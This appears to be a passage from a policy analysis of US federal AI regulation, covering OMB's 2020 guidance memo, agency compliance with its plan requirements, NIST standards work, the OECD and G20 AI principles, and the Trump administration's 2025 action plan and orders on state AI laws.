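Agencies' plans suggest that the older problems with data and computers now also hold back their use of AI. FedScoop found that data and computing infrastructure were again among the most common barriers in agencies' 2025 AI plans. The Transportation Department, which owns the highway dataset, listed poor access to computing tools, a shortage of data ready for AI, and slow security and compliance processes, and said a lack of ideas was not its main problem.

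## Regulation, technical standards and international principles

Under the order, OMB would tell regulators how to approach new rules for AI that companies build and sell. Each regulator would then report what it could regulate and what it planned to do. The rules for agencies' own AI do not bind private companies.

### The guidance and its deadlines

OMB had to write the guidance with three White House offices, publish a draft for public comment and issue the final memo by August 10, 2019. Its *Request for Comments on a Draft Memorandum* (2020) appeared on January 13, 2020, five months after the final memo was due. The final version, *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2020), or M-21-06, came out on November 17, 2020, 15 months late and two weeks after Trump lost the presidential election. Agencies had until May 17, 2021 to file their plans, and Joe Biden was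 president by then.

The memo instructs regulators and imposes no duties on companies. It focuses on "narrow" AI, meaning systems that learn to do specialized tasks. OMB's draft expressly excluded "strong" or "general" AI as more theoretical. The final version omits that sentence but keeps the focus on narrow AI, a term that doesn't fit today's general-purpose language models well.

### The argument against early regulation

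In the report, published while the draft was open for comment, OSTP argued for restraint. Many existing laws, such as the ban on discrimination in hiring, apply whether or not a company uses AI. Others may block AI by accident, such as those written on the assumption that every car would have a human driver. OSTP wrote that it was "not prudent for regulatory agencies to regulate against imagined harms". It added that avoiding AI because of possible harms could be just as problematic, since people would lose the benefits.

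The point about lost benefits is a good one, since a rule that keeps an accurate diagnostic tool off the market can hurt patients, even if nobody can say which ones. But "imagined" is a poor test for when to regulate, because any harm that has not happened yet is in some sense imagined. Aviation regulators check a new aircraft's design without waiting for a crash. The decision to regulate should depend on how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. OMB took this more careful approach in the memo, telling agencies to look for unacceptable harms and for harms whose expected costs exceed the expected benefits, both of which can be identified before any harm occurs.

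OSTP's examples of barriers already coming down were modest:

- The Transportation Department had published voluntary guidance on automated vehicles.
- The Food and Drug Administration had proposed a way for makers of AI medical software to keep modifying their products as they learned from real-world use.
- The Federal Aviation Administration was letting states and localities run drone operations that its rules had previously prohibited.

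Only the drone program had changed what anyone could legally do, and Trump had launched it 16 months before he signed the order.

### What regulators must weigh

OSTP summed up the draft in three goals: engage the public, limit regulatory overreach and promote trustworthy AI. The memo itself has ten principles, which OMB kept from the draft with some changes in wording:

1. Public trust: promote AI that is reliable and robust, and protect privacy.
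2. Public participation: let the public comment at every stage of rulemaking.
3. Scientific integrity: base rules on good evidence and explain the need for them.
4. Risk assessment: decide which risks are acceptable, without trying to remove them all.
5. Benefits and costs: count both, including who gains and who loses.
6. Flexibility: set performance goals and avoid dictating technical designs.
7. Fairness: consider whether AI would increase or reduce unlawful discrimination.
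8. Disclosure: consider whether people need to know that AI is in use, or how it works.
9. Safety and security: consider how systems could fail and how attackers could exploit them.
10. Coordination: work with other agencies so that policies are consistent.

Before proposing a rule, an agency must identify the problem and check whether federal, state or local rules already deal with it. It must then consider options short of regulation. OMB listed four: guidance for a particular industry, pilot programs with waivers from existing rules, voluntary technical standards and other voluntary frameworks. If the agency still wants a rule, it should estimate the costs and benefits of each alternative, in money where possible. For low-risk AI, requiring disclosure or educating consumers may be enough. For riskier systems, agencies should consider the effects on individuals, the need for backup systems,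 and how to detect and correct errors.

The OMB memo's most important instruction is to compare AI with whatever it would replace. Suppose a lender's software wrongly rejects 4% of creditworthy applicants, while its loan officers wrongly reject 6%. A regulator following the memo would treat the software as an improvement, even though it still harms some applicants. In the final version, OMB added that if AI lowers a risk, the relevant rules "presumably should permit that application".

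This is a sensible starting point, but software that makes fewer mistakes overall might still make more of them about one group of applicants. OMB partly allowed for this by telling agencies to ask whether AI changes the type of errors and how its costs and benefits are distributed. An agency would need detailed data from companies to answer either question, and the memo gave agencies no new power to demand it.

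In *New White House guidance downplays important AI harms*, the think tank Brookings called the final memo reasoned and nuanced but saw "real causes for concern" about its long-term effect on regulation.

### State laws in the memo

In a memo, OMB told agencies that they may in some circumstances use their authority against "inconsistent, burdensome, and duplicative" state laws that prevent a national market. The concern is that a company selling the same product in 50 states could face 50 sets of rules. The memo did not override any state law, and agencies could use only the powers they already had.

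In the memo's next sentence, OMB wrote that agencies should consider not regulating at all where a uniform national standard is not essential, which would often leave the matter to the states. OMB kept this sentence and the one before it almost unchanged from the draft. It never explained when a national standard is essential, although one major supporter asked it to.

### Two comments and the final text

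The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2020), the country's largest business lobby, "strongly endorses" the draft in its comment. It wanted agencies to first consider whether AI needed any specific action, and asked for several changes that would make new rules harder to justify. The think tank American Action Forum also supported a light approach, through what it called "soft law".

Amnesty International's *Comment on Proposed Artificial Intelligence Regulations* (2020) argued that AI was already contributing to discrimination and that companies had moved faster than the safeguards. It asked for regular audits, assessments of AI's effects on human rights, and a right to a remedy for people harmed by AI.

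| Request | From | Final memo |
|---|---|---|
| Cover independent regulators, such as the Federal Trade Commission | Chamber | Added |
| Require a clear public policy need for new rules | Chamber | Added |
| Keep rules neutral between technologies | Chamber | Added |
| Stop asking agencies to consider ways of "guaranteeing" that systems are resilient | Chamber | Changed to "providing" |
| Define when a national standard is "essential" | Chamber | Not added |
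| Require human rights impact assessments | Amnesty | Not added |
| Require regular audits of AI systems | Amnesty | Not added |
| Provide an explicit right to a remedy | Amnesty | Not added |

The final text clearly moved closer to what the Chamber wanted, but the matches do not prove that OMB acted on the Chamber's letter, because others may have asked for the same things. OMB also deleted a reminder that training data must be good enough for its intended use, although the Chamber had only asked for a definition of "sufficient quality".

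Some changes did favor the public. Agencies now "must" offer ample opportunities for participation, where the draft had said "should". OMB acknowledged that regulation may be needed to protect privacy. It also required agencies to post their plans online, while the draft only required them to send the plans to OMB.

The two groups disagreed about how much to regulate and about whether every harm can be weighed against benefits. Under OMB's method, an agency weighs a loss of privacy against benefits. Amnesty held that human rights "must never be compromised", which means some harms are unacceptable whatever the benefits. OMB could not have created a general right to a remedy by memo, but it could have told agencies to consider one in their rules. It could also have asked for human rights assessments without giving up cost-benefit analysis.

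Amnesty's best evidence of real harm was a study in which researchers rebuilt a predictive policing program and ran it on crime data from Oakland, California. Police had recorded more crime in areas with more Black residents, so the program sent more officers there. Those officers would make more arrests, which would reinforce the program's predictions. But the memo does not cover government uses of AI, such as policing. The privacy group EPIC (2020) had asked OMB to include them, but OMB left them out, and Trump dealt with them in a separate order two weeks later.

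### What the agencies filed

OMB gave agencies a template with five headings: their legal authority to regulate AI, the information they collect about it, their priority uses of AI, the rules that hinder it, and any regulations they plan. By November 2022, a year and a half after the deadline, Lawrence and colleagues could find plans from only five of the 41 agencies they checked. These were the Departments of Energy, Health and Human Services (HHS) and Veterans Affairs, the Environmental Protection Agency, and the US Agency for International Development.

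The Energy Department wrote "None" under every heading. HHS listed 11 statutes that directly or indirectly let it regulate AI, more than 32 collections of information, 12 priority uses, 10 barriers and 4 planned regulatory actions. The two departments do different work, and HHS includes the Food and Drug Administration, which has regulated medical software for years. OMB's wording may also explain part of the gap, because OMB asked for statutes about regulations "specifically" on AI, and an agency that read this literally could leave out the general safety laws it would use. The wording cannot explain why the Energy Department, a major funder of AI research, named no priority uses either.

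The 12% filing rate may slightly understate compliance, because the researchers had to estimate which agencies the requirement covered, and some of the 41 may not have had to file. Even so, the Transportation Department, whose work on automated vehicles OSTP had presented as a model, had not posted a plan. The Departments of Commerce, Homeland Security, and Housing and Urban Development had not posted plans either.

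Agencies' compliance was much better a few years later. *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (Wang, Suzgun and colleagues, 2025) examined the plans that OMB required in 2024 for agencies' own use of AI. Of 35 large agencies, 30 (86%) had published a plan or a statement that they did not use AI. The two rates are not strictly comparable, because the earlier group of 41 included small regulators and the later plans covered a different subject. A fairer comparison is to follow the same departments, and Transportation, Commerce, Homeland Security, and Housing and Urban Development all filed in 2024.

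By then, AI had become far more prominent, agencies had to appoint chief AI officers, and the administration that wrote the 2024 requirement was still in office when the plans came due. Wang and colleagues stressed the role of senior leaders, but the 2019 order had little support from them by May 2021, because OMB had finished its memo just two months before the administration left office.

### Technical standards

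The order's work on standards went more smoothly. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and tests, finished its plan for the government's role in AI standards on August 9, 2019, one day before the deadline. An AI standard might specify how to measure the error rate of face recognition software so that buyers can compare products.

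NIST recommended that agencies coordinate their standards work, build expertise, fund research on measuring trustworthiness, expand partnerships with companies, and work with other countries. It did not propose that the government write the standards itself, and OSTP likewise wanted standards to be voluntary and "market-driven", with the private sector leading.

The main argument for relying on voluntary standards is that companies know the technology best and can revise a standard faster than an agency can rewrite a regulation. Federal law has also required agencies since 1996 to use standards from voluntary bodies in their purchasing and regulation unless doing so is unlawful or impractical. A voluntary standard can therefore become compulsory in effect if a regulator adopts it or an agency buys only products that meet it.

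The drawback is that large companies can afford to send more people to the meetings where standards are written. OMB recognized this in the final memo and warned agencies not to help established companies entrench themselves or keep out new ones. A purely voluntary standard also does little about a company that ignores it.

NIST published its best-known work on AI, a framework for managing AI risks, in January 2023, as required by the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. The framework, which is also voluntary, helps organizations identify, measure and manage the risks of their systems. Under Biden, NIST also gained an AI Safety Institute to test advanced models. This went well beyond the 2019 plan, under which NIST helped others agree on tests. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 and told it to concentrate on national security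 risks and on keeping American companies competitive. The center still tests leading models under voluntary agreements with developers, and in early 2026 it began an initiative on standards for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision.

### The OECD and G20 principles

In May 2019 the United States and 41 other countries endorsed the OECD's AI Principles. The first five describe how AI should work:

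1. It should contribute to inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being.
2. It should respect human-centered values and fairness.
3. It should be transparent and explainable.
4. It should be robust, secure and safe.
5. The people and organizations behind it should be accountable.

The other five are recommendations to governments:

1. Invest in AI research and development.
2. Foster a digital ecosystem for AI, including access to data.
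3. Provide a policy environment that helps AI move from research into use.
4. Build people's skills and prepare for changes in the labor market.
5. Cooperate internationally.

The OECD principles are very broad and not legally binding. The OECD expects governments to make a serious effort to follow them but cannot punish those that don't. OSTP noted that the principles reflected many priorities of the American AI Initiative, so the United States could endorse them without changing its plans.

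OSTP wrote that the United States "led historic efforts" at the OECD to develop the principles, but it did not describe what American officials contributed. "Led" is a generous word for one country's part in a joint text. An OECD group of more than 50 experts from governments, companies, unions, universities and civil society prepared the proposal, with a South Korean as chair. American officials took part, and US support mattered because so many leading AI companies are American.

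OSTP also overstated what happened at the G20, a group of major economies that includes China and Russia. According to the report's international chapter, the G20 "also adopted these principles" in June 2019. G20 ministers supported the first five principles but only "took note" of the five recommendations to governments. G20 leaders then welcomed the result as "non-binding". The executive summary's phrase, "similar AI principles", is more accurate.

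The report does not mention the Global Partnership on AI, a body that France and Canada were setting up to bring experts and governments together. In early 2020 the United States was the only G7 country that had not agreed to join, and its officials worried that the partnership would duplicate the OECD's work and slow innovation. OSTP probably had the partnership in mind when it complained of "overlapping initiatives" and called for working through organizations that already had resources and plans. The United States decided to join in May 2020, presenting the partnership as a way for democracies to counter China's use of AI, and became a founding member that June. In 2024 the partnership merged its work with the OECD's.

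The OECD revised its principles in May 2024, after the spread of systems that generate text and images. It kept the ten-part structure but gave more attention to misinformation and the environment. It also added that people should be able to override, repair or shut down AI systems that risk causing undue harm.

By then the United States was also working with allies on AI safety, but Trump's second administration has been much more hostile to international rules. In February 2025 it declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, where Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation. In 2020, Michael Kratsios and his deputy had listed the international statement of principles among the first Trump administration's achievements. Kratsios, who co-signed OSTP's 2020 report and later became head of the office, told the United Nations in September 2025 that the United States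 rejected centralized control and global governance of AI. He repeated this position at the New Delhi summit in February 2026.

### The 2025 action plan and orders

Trump's Executive Order 14179 of January 2025 called for a new plan to keep the country ahead in AI, and the White House published its AI Action Plan that July. Much of the plan resembles the 2020 approach, treating regulation mainly as a possible obstacle to innovation and supporting voluntary standards and places where companies can test AI under relaxed rules. OSTP also asked the public which federal rules "unnecessarily hinder" AI, a question similar to one most agencies had failed to answer in their plans. The Chamber of Commerce again approved, and Richards (2025) wrote on its behalf that it "strongly supports" the action plan. EPIC's *Comments from the Electronic Privacy Information Center* rejected the premise of OSTP's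 question, arguing that existing laws protect people affected by AI.

Other parts of the plan are new. It told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its risk framework. It also called for exporting complete packages of American AI technology to allies, and criticized international bodies, including the OECD, for promoting burdensome rules and vague codes of conduct. But the government has become more concerned about some dangers than it was in 2020. The plan called for testing advanced models for national security risks, such as whether they could help someone develop biological weapons, which regulators in 2020 could easily have counted among the "imagined harms".

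The biggest change concerns state laws. The action plan directed agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding some federal money. In December 2025 Trump went further with Executive Order 14365, which directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify laws it considers too burdensome. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband funding. Trump also asked advisers to draft legislation that would override conflicting state laws, with exceptions for areas such as child safety.

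The 2025 order and OMB's memo both raise concerns about 50 different sets of rules, but the memo left agencies to decide case by case whether a national standard was essential. The 2025 order is based on the view that the country needs one national framework, and it directs the government to act against state laws before Congress has passed one. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so the outcome depends on the courts, Congress and the powers agencies already have.
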